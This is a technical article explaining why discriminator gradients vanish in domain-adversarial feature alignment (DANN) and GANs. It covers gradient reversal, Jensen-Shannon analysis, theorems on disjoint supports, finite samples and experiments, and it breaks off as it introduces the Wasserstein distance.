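# Vanishing discriminator gradients in adversarial feature alignment

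## How a discriminator trains an encoder

Adversarial feature alignment trains a neural network to produce the same kind of internal representation for two datasets. One network, the encoder, turns each input into a vector of numbers called features. A second network, the discriminator, uses the features to estimate which dataset the input came from. Training improves the discriminator's estimates while changing the encoder to make them worse. The change to the encoder depends on a gradient, the rate at which the discriminator's loss (a number that measures its errors) changes with each of the encoder's parameters. Backpropagation computes this gradient by working from the discriminator's output back to the encoder. The problem of vanishing discriminator gradients occurs when this gradient shrinks towards zero while the two sets of features are still far apart, which stops alignment.

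"Adversarial training" here means this contest between two networks. The term can also mean training on inputs perturbed to cause errors, which lecture notes from Princeton University treat as a conceptually different subject.

### Labelled source, unlabelled target

The standard use of the method is unsupervised domain adaptation. An engineer has labelled examples from one distribution, the source domain, but only unlabelled examples from another, the target domain, and needs a classifier that works on the target. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of synthetic images, which come with labels in any quantity but look different from real photographs. In medicine, *Domain-Adversarial Adaptation from MURA to In-House Radiographs* (2026) adapts an elbow-fracture classifier from the MURA collection of radiographs to a small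 local set, and *ALIGN* (2026) uses the method to remove differences between recording sessions in a speech neuroprosthesis, a device that decodes speech from neural signals.

The encoder's features also go to a task classifier, which predicts the label (fracture or no fracture). It trains only on source examples, since only those have labels. The hope is that if source and target features follow the same distribution, a classifier that works on source features will also work on target features.

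Ganin and colleagues build on a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues that bounds a classifier's error on the target domain. Leaving aside terms for sample size, this error is at most the sum of the classifier's error on the source domain, a divergence between the two distributions, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. Alignment can lower only the divergence. If no single classifier does well on both domains, the bound stays high however well the features match.

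The divergence in the theorem depends on how well a classifier can separate the domains. A practical estimate is $2(1-2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to tell source from target. The estimate is 0 if the classifier does no better than chance and 2 if it makes no errors. The discriminator thus provides an estimate of the divergence, and training adjusts the encoder to reduce that estimate.

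### The objective and gradient reversal

Write $z=f(x)$ for the features that the encoder $f$ computes from an input $x$. The discriminator first computes a logit $s(z)$, which can be any real number, and then turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function:

$$d(z)=\sigma(s(z))=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(z)}}.$$

Here $d(z)$ is the estimated probability that $z$ came from the source. The discriminator's loss is the binary cross-entropy,

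$$L_{\text{dom}}=-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim S}\big[\log d(f(x))\big]-\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\log(1-d(f(x)))\big],$$

where $S$ and $T$ are the source and target distributions. With $L_{\text{task}}$ for the task classifier's loss on source data and $c$ for the classifier itself, the objective of the domain-adversarial neural network, or DANN, is

$$\min_{f,c}\;\max_{d}\;\; L_{\text{task}}(f,c)-\lambda\,L_{\text{dom}}(f,d).$$

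In *Discriminator-Free Adversarial Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Classification*, Kaloga and Kodrasi (2026) express the adversarial objective as $-\lambda L_{\text{dom}}$. The discriminator maximises this term, which is the same as minimising its own loss, $L_{\text{dom}}$, while the encoder minimises the term and so pushes that loss up. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much alignment counts relative to the task. The game is zero-sum because the encoder's adversarial loss is the negative of the discriminator's loss, apart from the weight.

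Standard optimisers lower a single loss with respect to all parameters at once, which does not fit an objective that one network lowers and another raises. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the discriminator. On the forward pass the layer copies the features unchanged. On the backward pass it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$. No real function behaves like this, so they describe the layer as a "pseudo-function" with two incompatible definitions, $R(z)=z$ and $dR/dz=-\lambda I$. With the layer in place, one forward pass and one backward pass update everything:

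$$\theta_f\leftarrow\theta_f-\mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_f}-\lambda\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_f}\right),\qquad
\theta_c\leftarrow\theta_c-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{task}}}{\partial\theta_c},\qquad
\theta_d\leftarrow\theta_d-\mu\frac{\partial L_{\text{dom}}}{\partial\theta_d},$$

where $\theta_f$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$ are the parameters of encoder, classifier and discriminator and $\mu$ is the learning rate. Without the minus sign in front of $\lambda$, the encoder would help the discriminator and drive the domains apart.

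The placement of $\lambda$ determines whether it affects the discriminator's learning. The 2014 version applies $\lambda$ inside the reversal layer, so a small $\lambda$ weakens the gradient to the encoder without slowing the discriminator. The 2015 version applies it to the domain loss, so a small $\lambda$ slows the discriminator as well. Both papers start $\lambda$ at or near zero in their deep networks and raise it during training.

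The method can work well. Ganin and Lempitsky tested it with handwritten digits as the source and the same digits blended into patches of colour photographs as the target. It raised target accuracy from 57.5% to 81.5%, compared with 98.9% for a network trained with the target labels. But they got no improvement when going from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers.

The older way to run such a game is to update the networks in turn. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator produces artificial samples and a discriminator tries to separate them from real ones. The training algorithm takes $k$ steps on the discriminator ($k$ was 1 in the paper's experiments), then one on the generator. This is meant to keep the discriminator near its optimum as long as the generator changes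 slowly, since training it to completion every time would take too much computation and overfit a finite dataset. Gradient reversal has no $k$ to choose, because it updates all the networks at once, computing each update from the same current parameters.

That simplification often does little harm. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017), which describes a related adversarial method, reports replacing a three-step alternating procedure with a reversal layer. The change made training faster, removed one setting that needed tuning, and kept image segmentation results at the same level. Theoretical results are less favourable. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, show that the reversed update is not gradient descent on any single function, and that it can lose its guarantee of settling at a local equilibrium unless the learning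 rate stays below a bound. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Free Lunch for Domain Adversarial Training*, analyse a toy version of DANN and find a convergence guarantee for alternating updates with a small enough learning rate, but none for simultaneous updates. They also describe alternation as common in DANN implementations, whereas Kaloga and Kodrasi present the single backward pass as normal practice, so a paper that reports "DANN" may mean either. These results concern oscillating gradients, which are not necessarily small.

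### Three factors in the encoder's gradient

What reaches the encoder from one example follows from the chain rule. Let $y$ be 1 for a source example and 0 for a target example. The loss on a source example is $-\log\sigma(s)$, whose derivative in the logit is $d-1$. On a target example it is $-\log(1-\sigma(s))$, with derivative $d$. Both cases fit the expression $d-y$, and the gradient of the example's domain loss $\ell$ is therefore

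$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial\theta_f}=\underbrace{(d(z)-y)}_{\text{loss slope}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\nabla_z s(z)^{\top}}_{\text{logit slope}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_f}}_{\text{encoder Jacobian}}.$$

The reversal layer then multiplies this by $-\lambda$.

The loss slope is a number between $-1$ and 1, and its size is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the wrong domain. For a source feature, the size is 0.5 when $d=0.5$, 0.01 when $d=0.99$, and 0.0001 when $d=0.9999$. This factor of the encoder's gradient is therefore small when the discriminator is confident and correct.

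The logit slope is a vector in feature space that points in the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Its magnitude has no built-in limit. A discriminator with large weights can have a steep logit even where its probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so a tiny loss slope does not guarantee that the product of the two slopes is small.

The encoder Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of each feature with respect to each encoder parameter, and it does not involve the discriminator. The same matrix multiplies the task gradient of a source example. If the encoder is still learning the task, the Jacobian is not the factor that has gone to zero, at least for source inputs.

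All three appear in Ganin and colleagues' pseudo-code for their simplest network, which has one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a linear discriminator with weight vector $u$. For a source example, the update contains $\lambda(1-d)$, followed by $u$ and the derivative of the hidden layer. The logit slope is constant for a linear discriminator but varies from point to point for a deep one.

Some of the theory groups the factors differently. Zhang and colleagues differentiate the probability $d$ instead of the logit $s$. Since $\nabla_z d=d(1-d)\nabla_z s$, the slope of the probability goes to zero wherever $d$ approaches 0 or 1, even if the logit stays steep. A claim that the discriminator is flat can therefore be confusing, because it may hold for the probability but not the logit. For a source example, both forms give the same gradient of $\log d$, because $\nabla_z\log d=\nabla_z d/d=(1-d)\nabla_z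 s$.

### The optimal discriminator and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

Now hold the encoder fixed and ask what the best possible discriminator looks like. Let $p_S(z)$ and $p_T(z)$ be the probability densities of source and target features. The discriminator's loss becomes an integral over feature space:

$$L_{\text{dom}}=-\int \Big[p_S(z)\log d(z)+p_T(z)\log(1-d(z))\Big]\,dz.$$

If the discriminator can be any function at all, its value at one point places no restriction on its value elsewhere, and the problem splits into a separate one for each $z$. For non-negative $a$ and $b$, not both zero, the expression $a\log y+b\log(1-y)$ is largest at $y=a/(a+b)$. This is the argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, and in feature space it gives

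$$d^*(z)=\frac{p_S(z)}{p_S(z)+p_T(z)},\qquad s^*(z)=\log\frac{p_S(z)}{p_T(z)}.$$

*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) describes the optimal discriminator $d^*$ as a local density ratio. Where the source feature density $p_S$ is three times the target feature density $p_T$, $d^*$ is 0.75 and its logit is $\log 3$, about 1.1, regardless of the densities elsewhere. The gradient of this logit is $\nabla\log p_S-\nabla\log p_T$, which exists only where both densities are positive and smooth.

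Putting $d^*$ back into the loss shows what the encoder is working against. Let $m=(p_S+p_T)/2$ be the even mixture of the two densities, so that $d^*=p_S/(2m)$ and $1-d^*=p_T/(2m)$. Then

$$-L_{\text{dom}}^*=\int p_S\log\frac{p_S}{2m}\,dz+\int p_T\log\frac{p_T}{2m}\,dz=-2\log 2+\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,m)+\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p\log(p/q)\,dz$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard but asymmetric measure of how far one distribution is from another. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is the average of the two terms, $\mathrm{JS}=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_S\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,m)$, and so

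$$L_{\text{dom}}^*=2\log 2-2\,\mathrm{JS}(p_S,p_T).$$

An encoder that maximises the loss of an optimal discriminator minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two feature distributions. This divergence is symmetric, and its square root is a true distance (*Some Theoretical Properties of GANs*, 2018). It is zero only when the distributions are equal, and it reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.69, when their supports (the regions that contain their probability) are disjoint. The optimal discriminator's loss therefore ranges from about 1.39 when the distributions are equal to 0 when their supports are disjoint.

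The optimal discriminator depends on the encoder, but backpropagation treats it as fixed. Ignoring this dependence does not change the encoder's gradient at the optimum, because a small change in $d$ around its best value leaves the loss unchanged to first order. Where the Jensen-Shannon divergence is differentiable, the gradient of the encoder's adversarial loss through the frozen optimal discriminator is therefore exactly $2\lambda$ times the gradient of the divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues use a version of this argument to prove that their game converges, assuming networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step.

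*f-Domain-Adversarial Learning* (2021) confirms the Jensen-Shannon interpretation of DANN under mild assumptions, but objects that DANN's discrepancy leaves out the task classifier. In practice, the discriminator is a finite network that is rarely at its optimum, so its loss is at or above $L_{\text{dom}}^*$ and gives only a lower bound, $\mathrm{JS}\ge\log 2-L_{\text{dom}}/2$. A loss near 1.39 may mean that the features match or that the discriminator is poor. The data are also finite, and the divergence between samples can differ from the true divergence. Zhang and colleagues cite two identical Gaussian distributions for which the divergence between samples is, with high probability, $\log 2$, although the true divergence is zero.

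### From the GAN to the encoder

Much of the theory of vanishing gradients comes from work on GANs. It carries over with a change of vocabulary:

| In a GAN | In feature alignment |
|---|---|
| Random noise | Input from the target domain |
| Generator | Encoder |
| Generated sample | Target feature |
| Real sample | Source feature |
| Probability that a sample is real | Probability that a feature came from the source |

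The method in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) most closely resembles a GAN. It first trains an encoder and a classifier on the source data, then freezes the encoder. A second encoder, which starts as a copy of the first, learns to map target inputs onto the source features. The source features stay fixed, like the real data in a GAN.

DANN uses one encoder for both domains, so the discriminator has to follow two moving distributions. In a GAN, the real-data half of the discriminator's loss contains no generator parameters and so gives the generator no gradient. In DANN, both halves depend on the encoder, so source and target features both receive an adversarial gradient. Tzeng and colleagues warn that one common GAN loss can oscillate in this situation, because the discriminator can respond to a successful encoder by flipping its predictions.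 They add that a shared encoder may be harder to optimise, since a single network must handle images from two domains.

The other difference is that an encoder in DANN also receives a gradient from the task loss, whereas a generator in a plain GAN learns only through its discriminator and stops changing if that gradient vanishes. Zhang and colleagues note that when the adversarial term supplies no gradient, training proceeds like ordinary training on the task. The failure is therefore easy to miss, because the task loss keeps falling and source accuracy keeps rising, while there are no target labels to check against. The task gradient also keeps moving the features of both domains, and may happen to bring them closer or push them apart. The clearest warning is a discriminator loss that stays near zero on held-out data. By the bound above, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is then close to its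 maximum, and the features have not aligned.

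## Why a near-optimal discriminator passes no gradient

The smallest possible alignment problem has one source feature, at $z=+1$, and one target feature, at $z=-1$. The discriminator is $d(z)=\sigma(wz)$, with a single positive weight $w$. Its logit, $wz$, has slope $w$ everywhere. The loss slope at the target feature is $d(-1)=\sigma(-w)$. With $\lambda=1$, the reversed gradient on the target feature therefore has size $w\,\sigma(-w)$. It pushes the target feature towards the source feature, which receives an equal push in the opposite direction.

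| Weight $w$ | Probability given to the wrong domain | Discriminator's loss | Size of the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 100% |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.013 | 0.033 | 100% |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.000091 | 0.00045 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.000000004 | 0.00000004 | 100% |

The discriminator classifies both features correctly in every row, and the features stay the same distance apart. Only the discriminator's confidence changes. A perfectly accurate discriminator passes a useful gradient while its confidence is modest, but that gradient shrinks to almost nothing as its confidence becomes extreme.

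The encoder's gradient is also zero at $w=0$, where the discriminator's logit is flat, and it peaks at about 0.28 near $w=1.3$. Training pushes $w$ past this peak because the discriminator's loss, $2\log(1+e^{-w})$, keeps falling as $w$ increases, so no finite weight is optimal. If the features stay fixed and $w$ follows plain gradient descent, $w$ grows like the logarithm of the number of steps, and the encoder's gradient shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

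Moving the features closer together only delays the vanishing gradient. With the features at $\pm0.1$ and $w=20$, the gradient has size 2.4, far larger than in any row of the table. But if training raises $w$ to 200, the discriminator becomes confident again and the gradient falls to 0.0000004.

### Perfect discriminators

In practice, features form clouds of points, and a discriminator can be this confident about all of them only if the clouds do not overlap. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, argue that this is normal in a GAN. An optimal discriminator has zero loss only if the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, yet a discriminator trained to convergence reaches an error close to zero even when the generated images look good. They conclude that the real and generated distributions either have disjoint supports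 or have no densities, which happens when a distribution puts all its probability on a set of zero volume.

Their first lemma explains why a generator produces such a set. Suppose that a generator turns 100 random numbers into a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, which has 12,288 values. If the generator is an ordinary neural network, the images it can produce form a thin set of at most 100 dimensions in the 12,288-dimensional space. This is not true of every function, since a Peano curve has one input and fills a square. In a network of rectifier units, which output either zero or their input, each pattern of active and inactive units makes the network linear. There are finitely many patterns, so the output lies in a finite union of flat pieces, each with no more dimensions than the input. Arjovsky and Bottou prove a similar result for smooth, strictly increasing activation functions such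 as the sigmoid, with curved pieces called manifolds in place of flat ones. They also cite evidence that real images concentrate near a low-dimensional manifold.

The first theorem (2.1 in the paper) covers supports that lie in two disjoint, closed and bounded sets. Such sets are some positive distance $\delta$ apart, so they still do not touch when each is thickened by $\delta/3$. A smooth function can therefore equal 1 on the thickened source set and 0 on the thickened target set. As a discriminator, this function makes no errors and has zero loss, so it is optimal. It is also constant around every data point, so its gradient there is exactly zero. In the two-point example, $\delta$ is 2, and the discriminator equals 0 from $-5/3$ to $-1/3$, rises between $-1/3$ and $1/3$, and equals 1 from $1/3$ to $5/3$.

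Any differentiable discriminator, not just the one Arjovsky and Bottou constructed, must be flat at a target feature where it outputs exactly 0, because a probability cannot go below 0 and the output is therefore at a minimum. It must also be flat at a source feature where it outputs exactly 1, since that is the maximum. *Continuous Adversarial Flow Models* (2026), which proposes a method for image generation, similarly describes an optimal discriminator as having a steep boundary between the supports and almost no gradient around the generated samples.

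Theorem 2.2 allows the supports to cross. Two lines in a plane usually cross at a single point, and two surfaces in three dimensions usually meet along a curve. In general, manifolds of dimension $m$ and $p$ in a $d$-dimensional space meet in a set of dimension $m+p-d$, or not at all. If neither manifold fills the space, the intersection has a lower dimension than either manifold. A distribution that spreads smoothly over its manifold gives such a set probability zero, so a discriminator can be right with probability 1 whatever its output at the crossing. Away from the crossing, each data point is some distance from the other manifold, and the discriminator can be constant in a small ball around that point.

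The exception is what Arjovsky and Bottou call perfect alignment, such as two curves that coincide along a segment or touch without crossing. Formally, two manifolds perfectly align if, at some shared point, their tangent directions together do not span the whole space. They argue that this case can safely be ignored, because shifting the two manifolds by independent random amounts, however small, removes it with probability 1.

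Under these conditions the Jensen-Shannon divergence is $\log 2$ and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite in both directions, even if the manifolds are extremely close (Theorem 2.3). In the two-point example, moving the target feature from $-1$ to 0.99 brings it almost onto the source feature but leaves the Jensen-Shannon divergence at $\log 2$. Because the divergence stays constant, its gradient is zero and gradient descent cannot reduce it. This agrees with the previous section's result that the gradient through an optimal discriminator is proportional to the gradient of the divergence.

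### The bound on the gradient

A trained network never equals the perfect discriminator exactly, so Arjovsky and Bottou also derive a bound for approximations (Theorem 2.4). Write $d^*$ for the perfect discriminator and $d$ for the actual one. They measure the difference between the two by

$$\|d-d^*\|=\sup_z\Big(|d(z)-d^*(z)|+\|\nabla_z d(z)-\nabla_z d^*(z)\|\Big),$$

the largest combined error in value and gradient at any point. Let this be less than $\epsilon$, and let $M^2$ be an upper limit on the mean squared size of the encoder Jacobian. With target features in the role of generated samples, the result is

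$$\Big\|\nabla_{\theta_f}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim T}\big[\log(1-d(f(x)))\big]\Big\|<M\,\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}.$$

By the chain rule, the gradient for one target example is $-\nabla_z d$ times the encoder Jacobian, divided by $1-d$. Both $d^*$ and its gradient are zero on the target support, so $\nabla_z d$ has size less than $\epsilon$ and $1-d$ is greater than $1-\epsilon$. Averaging over the examples gives the bound. The bound equals $M$ for $\epsilon=0.5$ and about $0.0101M$ for $\epsilon=0.01$, and the gradient goes to zero as $\epsilon$ does.

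The result depends on the discriminator's gradients being close to the optimum as well as its values. Accurate values are not enough. Suppose that near the target feature at $-1$, the discriminator is

$$d(z)=\epsilon+\epsilon\sin\!\left(\frac{z+1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

Its value stays between 0 and $2\epsilon$, so with $\epsilon=0.001$ it is almost perfect. But its slope at $-1$ is exactly 1, and the target feature receives a gradient of magnitude about 1, nearly four times the maximum for the discriminator in the table. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the discriminator's values at the data, so it does not penalise these ripples. Arjovsky and Bottou point out that neural networks can approximate a function and its gradient together. This means a suitable network exists, but training on the cross-entropy may not find it.

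The bound is also limited when the supports cross. Near the crossing, $d^*=1$ at source features and $d^*=0$ at target features. No continuous discriminator can be close to both values there, so none can satisfy the condition for $\epsilon$ below 0.5. This region may hold little probability, but the discriminator has to be very steep there, and the theorem does not rule out a sizeable contribution from it. The bound is most reliable when a clear gap separates the supports.

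Where the bound applies, a discriminator close enough to optimal to estimate the Jensen-Shannon divergence accurately passes almost no gradient to the encoder. Stopping its training earlier keeps the gradient from vanishing, but the encoder then follows the gradient of something other than the divergence. Arjovsky and Bottou complain that this leaves the user to decide exactly how much to train the discriminator. The theorem cannot be used to make that decision, because it does not cover how quickly $\epsilon$ falls during training.

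### The general reason

The argument so far relies on the geometry of probabilities between 0 and 1. A simpler argument covers other losses and shows which property of the game makes the gradient vanish. Let the discriminator produce a score $s(z)$, and let its loss on a source feature be some function $\varphi(s)$. For cross-entropy, $\varphi(s)=\log(1+e^{-s})$. If the supports are disjoint, no target feature lies at the same point as a source feature, so an unrestricted discriminator can choose the score at each source feature solely to minimize $\varphi$.

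If $\varphi$ is differentiable and has its minimum at a finite score, its slope there is zero. If $\varphi$ is convex and keeps falling towards a lower limit without reaching it, its slope must shrink to zero, because otherwise $\varphi$ would eventually fall below the limit. The same reasoning applies to target features.

In a zero-sum game, the encoder's gradient from a source example is

$$-\lambda\,\varphi'(s)\,\cdot\,\nabla_z s(z)^{\top}\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_f},$$

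which contains the slope $\varphi'(s)$ that the discriminator has just driven to zero. The discriminator's own gradient contains the same factor, so the two networks lose their learning signal together. This holds whatever the shape of the score between the data points.

| Loss on a source feature | Best score | Slope at the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, $\log(1+e^{-s})$ | Infinity | Approaches 0 |
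| Least squares, $\tfrac12(s-1)^2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge, $\max(0,1-s)$ | Any value above 1 | 0 |
| Linear, $-s$ | None | Always $-1$ |

The linear loss avoids vanishing gradients because it has no minimum. For the same reason, it needs an external limit on the score, which Wasserstein methods impose with a Lipschitz constraint.

The slope of cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, so the gradient vanishes only when the logit slope $\nabla_z s$ does not grow fast enough to compensate. In the two-point example, the logit slope grows in proportion to $w$ while the loss slope falls like $e^{-w}$, so their product goes to zero. In the rippled discriminator, the logit slope does grow fast enough.

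Where the source and target densities overlap, the optimal discriminator balances the two losses, so that $p_S(z)(d^*(z)-1)+p_T(z)\,d^*(z)=0$, but neither loss has zero slope. The source and target terms cancel at each point in feature space, but they come from different inputs and pass through different encoder Jacobians, so their effects on the encoder's parameters do not generally cancel.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Lipschitz Generative Adversarial Nets*, identify a separate problem, which they call an uninformative gradient. They split the gradient on a generated sample into a scalar, the loss slope, and a vector that sets the direction. Vanishing is a problem with the scalar or the overall size, but even a large gradient can have an uninformative direction. This happens when the optimal score at a point depends only on the densities at that point, because the score around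 an isolated generated sample then contains no information about where the real data are. In their example, two distributions assign different probabilities to the same set of separate points, and the gradient does not vanish but its direction is still of no use.

They list the original GAN as having both problems, and the least-squares GAN as having only uninformative gradients. The zero slope for least squares in the table applies to the zero-sum case, but the least-squares GAN is not zero-sum. Its generator has its own loss, with a target score different from the one the discriminator assigns to generated samples, so the slope at the discriminator's optimum is not zero. Giving the generator its own loss can restore the size of the gradient, but it cannot by itself supply a direction that the discriminator has not learned.

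### From generators to encoders

Zhang and colleagues restate these theorems for feature distributions. In DANN both halves of the domain loss depend on the encoder, so both have to vanish. They assume that the size of the encoder Jacobian never exceeds a constant $C$, and that the discriminator is within $\epsilon$ of the perfect one. Source examples then contribute less than $C\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$ to the gradient, and target examples contribute less than the same amount. The total is below

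$$\frac{2C\epsilon}{1-\epsilon},$$

which goes to zero with $\epsilon$. This is their Proposition 4. Proposition 5 extends it to $K$ domains and a discriminator that outputs one probability for each. Every domain must be perfectly separable from all the others combined, and the limit becomes $KC\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)$.

Increasing the alignment weight $\lambda$ does not solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues note that $\lambda$ only rescales the gradient of the divergence, and that this gradient is zero when the supports are disjoint. If the discriminator is merely close to optimal, a larger weight could in principle compensate, but it would have to be impractically large. In the two-point example, $\lambda$ would have to be about 6.5 million at $w=20$ to match the gradient at $w=1$.

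Their definition of "within $\epsilon$" is stricter than the one used by Arjovsky and Bottou. It requires the error in the discriminator's value plus the size of its gradient to be below $\epsilon$ throughout feature space. If that space includes the straight line between a source and a target feature, this is impossible for small $\epsilon$. The probability has to climb from below $\epsilon$ to above $1-\epsilon$ along the line, so for features a distance $\delta$ apart, the slope must exceed $(1-2\epsilon)/\delta$ somewhere. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the condition could hold only if the features were more than 98 units apart. But the proof uses the condition only at the features themselves, so the result still holds if the condition is required only there.

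The theorems require disjoint or low-dimensional supports, and it is harder to establish whether feature distributions have them. The lemma about generators does not carry over directly, because a generator expands a short vector into a large image, while an encoder compresses its input. For example, an encoder might reduce a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, to 256 features. The lemma then limits the features to at most 150,528 dimensions, which is no restriction in a 256-dimensional space.

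Any restriction must come from the data. If the images lie on a manifold of, say, 50 dimensions, the features lie on a set of at most about 50 dimensions, because networks of this kind do not add dimensions. That set has no volume in a 2,048-dimensional feature space, but it could fill a 20-dimensional bottleneck layer. If the features fill their space, the two domains' densities can overlap over a large region, and then no perfect discriminator exists.

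A shared encoder also weakens the argument against perfect alignment. Independent random shifts are a reasonable model for a GAN because real and generated images have separate origins, but in DANN the same network produces both sets of features. If its last layer maps everything into a 10-dimensional subspace of a 256-dimensional feature space, source and target features both lie in that subspace and may overlap fully within it. This is perfect alignment by the definition above. A rectifier unit that outputs zero for every input from both domains can have the same effect.

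Cai, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Residual Transform Networks*, apply the manifold argument to domain adaptation but do not test it on features. They cite Arjovsky and Bottou for the claim that source and target features lie on low-dimensional manifolds, derive a divergence of $\log 2$, and conclude that the gradients of all the network's parameters are zero. This conclusion is too strong even if the manifold assumption holds, because the task loss still supplies a gradient.

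Suppose the two points are replaced with normal distributions centred at $+1$ and $-1$, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The optimal discriminator is again $\sigma(wz)$, but now with a finite weight of $w=8$. It classifies about 98% of features correctly. A target feature at exactly $-1$ receives a gradient of only 0.0027, but features in the region of overlap receive far more, which raises the average over the target distribution to about 0.27. When the distributions overlap, even an optimal discriminator with high accuracy can therefore pass a useful average gradient.

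### Finite samples

That calculation assumes unlimited data, but in practice a discriminator trains on finite sets of examples. Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019), in *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, prove that a finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated samples are disjoint with probability 1, even if the two distributions are identical. A continuous random variable has zero probability of taking any particular value, so a generated sample has zero probability of exactly matching a given real sample. Because there are finitely many pairs, the probability of any match is also zero.

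The proof requires continuous variables. It can fail for features if the same image appears in both datasets, or if the encoder maps many inputs to the same vector, for example when every rectifier unit in a layer outputs zero. Otherwise the result holds for source and target features, no matter how well the encoder has aligned their distributions.

A discriminator therefore has two optima. The theoretical optimum, the density ratio, is 0.5 everywhere when the distributions match. The optimum on a finite dataset outputs 1 at every source example and 0 at every target example. Training on the dataset pushes the discriminator towards this second optimum, which does not reflect the distance between the distributions. The maximal divergence between samples of identical Gaussians, described in the previous section, is an example.

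Whether a real discriminator can separate the source and target samples depends on its capacity. The sigmoid with a single weight cannot separate samples that are mixed together on a line, but a larger network can. Thanh-Tung and colleagues show that a network with one hidden layer can separate any two disjoint datasets if its number of parameters is on the order of the data's dimension times the total number of samples. For 2,000 source and 2,000 target examples with 256 features each, that is about a million parameters, which is a practical size. They also trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on samples from two Gaussian distributions for 10,000 iterations. It overfitted, and its output was still far from the theoretical optimum when they gave it a larger sample.

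A discriminator that perfectly separates a finite dataset does not necessarily have a vanishing gradient. Thanh-Tung and colleagues consider discriminators that classify every training example correctly by some margin, for example with probabilities of at least 0.6 for source examples and at most 0.4 for target examples. They observe that if the margin is small, the gradient at the data may be large enough to be useful. The discriminator with $w=1$ in the two-point example is one such discriminator.

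An overfitted discriminator may pass an erratic gradient rather than a uniformly small one. Suppose that a source feature and a target feature are 0.01 apart and the discriminator gives them probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. Between them the probability must have a slope of at least 90 somewhere, even if it is flat at both features. Gradients can thus vanish at the training examples but become very large in the narrow gaps between them. If the encoder moves a feature into such a gap, the gradient from that feature can outweigh all the others in the batch.

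### The frozen-generator experiment

Arjovsky and Bottou tested their theory on a DCGAN, a convolutional GAN for images. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 epochs and then froze the generator. They then trained a new discriminator from scratch against each frozen generator and measured the gradient that would have reached the generator under the zero-sum loss.

The new discriminator's error quickly fell towards zero in all three cases. Its accuracy reached 1, to the limit of numerical precision, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. The true number of iterations may be even lower, because the plotted values are running averages. The norm of the generator's gradient had fallen by up to five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations. Accuracy reached its maximum long before the gradient finished shrinking. The same happens in the two-point example, where the discriminator's confidence keeps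 growing after it stops making errors.

The generator trained for 25 epochs is the most informative case. Its samples were very good, and Arjovsky and Bottou thought its support probably intersected that of the real images. They take the discriminator's success as evidence that the distributions have no densities. Memorisation could also explain the near-zero error late in the run, because the set of real images was finite. It is a less plausible explanation for the perfect accuracy after 50 iterations, when the discriminator had seen only 50 batches.

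The experiment confirms that training a discriminator for long enough against a fixed generator removes almost all of the zero-sum gradient, even when the generator is already good. With the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew instead. But the discriminator took images as input, not features from a shared encoder, so the doubts about the dimension and alignment of feature distributions remain.

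A small gradient also affects GANs and DANN differently. Common optimisers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running average of its recent size, which can partly restore a GAN generator's gradient when it is small for every example. In DANN, the optimiser rescales the task and alignment gradients together, so the task gradient sets the scale and a tiny alignment gradient stays tiny relative to it.

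The greatest difference from ordinary training is that the generator did not move. Normally a discriminator takes one or a few steps before the encoder changes the features again, so it may never come near its optimum. In *When and Why Adversarial Training Improves PINNs*, Cao, So and colleagues (2026) describe a case where this seems decisive. They study neural networks that solve differential equations, with a discriminator that tries to distinguish the network's errors from a target of exactly zero. The supports are almost disjoint at the start, so the theory predicts a useless gradient, yet such methods often work well. On one equation, they varied the schedule from 1,000 network updates per discriminator update to 1,000 discriminator updates per network update. The final error was lowest at intermediate ratios. The error rose when the discriminator trained too much, in line with the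 bound, but also when the discriminator trained too little to provide a reliable gradient.

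## The case for replacing the divergence with the Wasserstein distance

In *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) attribute the vanishing gradient to the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Since the divergence is constant when the supports are disjoint, a better discriminator only gives a more accurate estimate of a gradient whose true value is zero. Their Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN, still trains two networks against each other but replaces the divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which shrinks as disjoint distributions approach each other.

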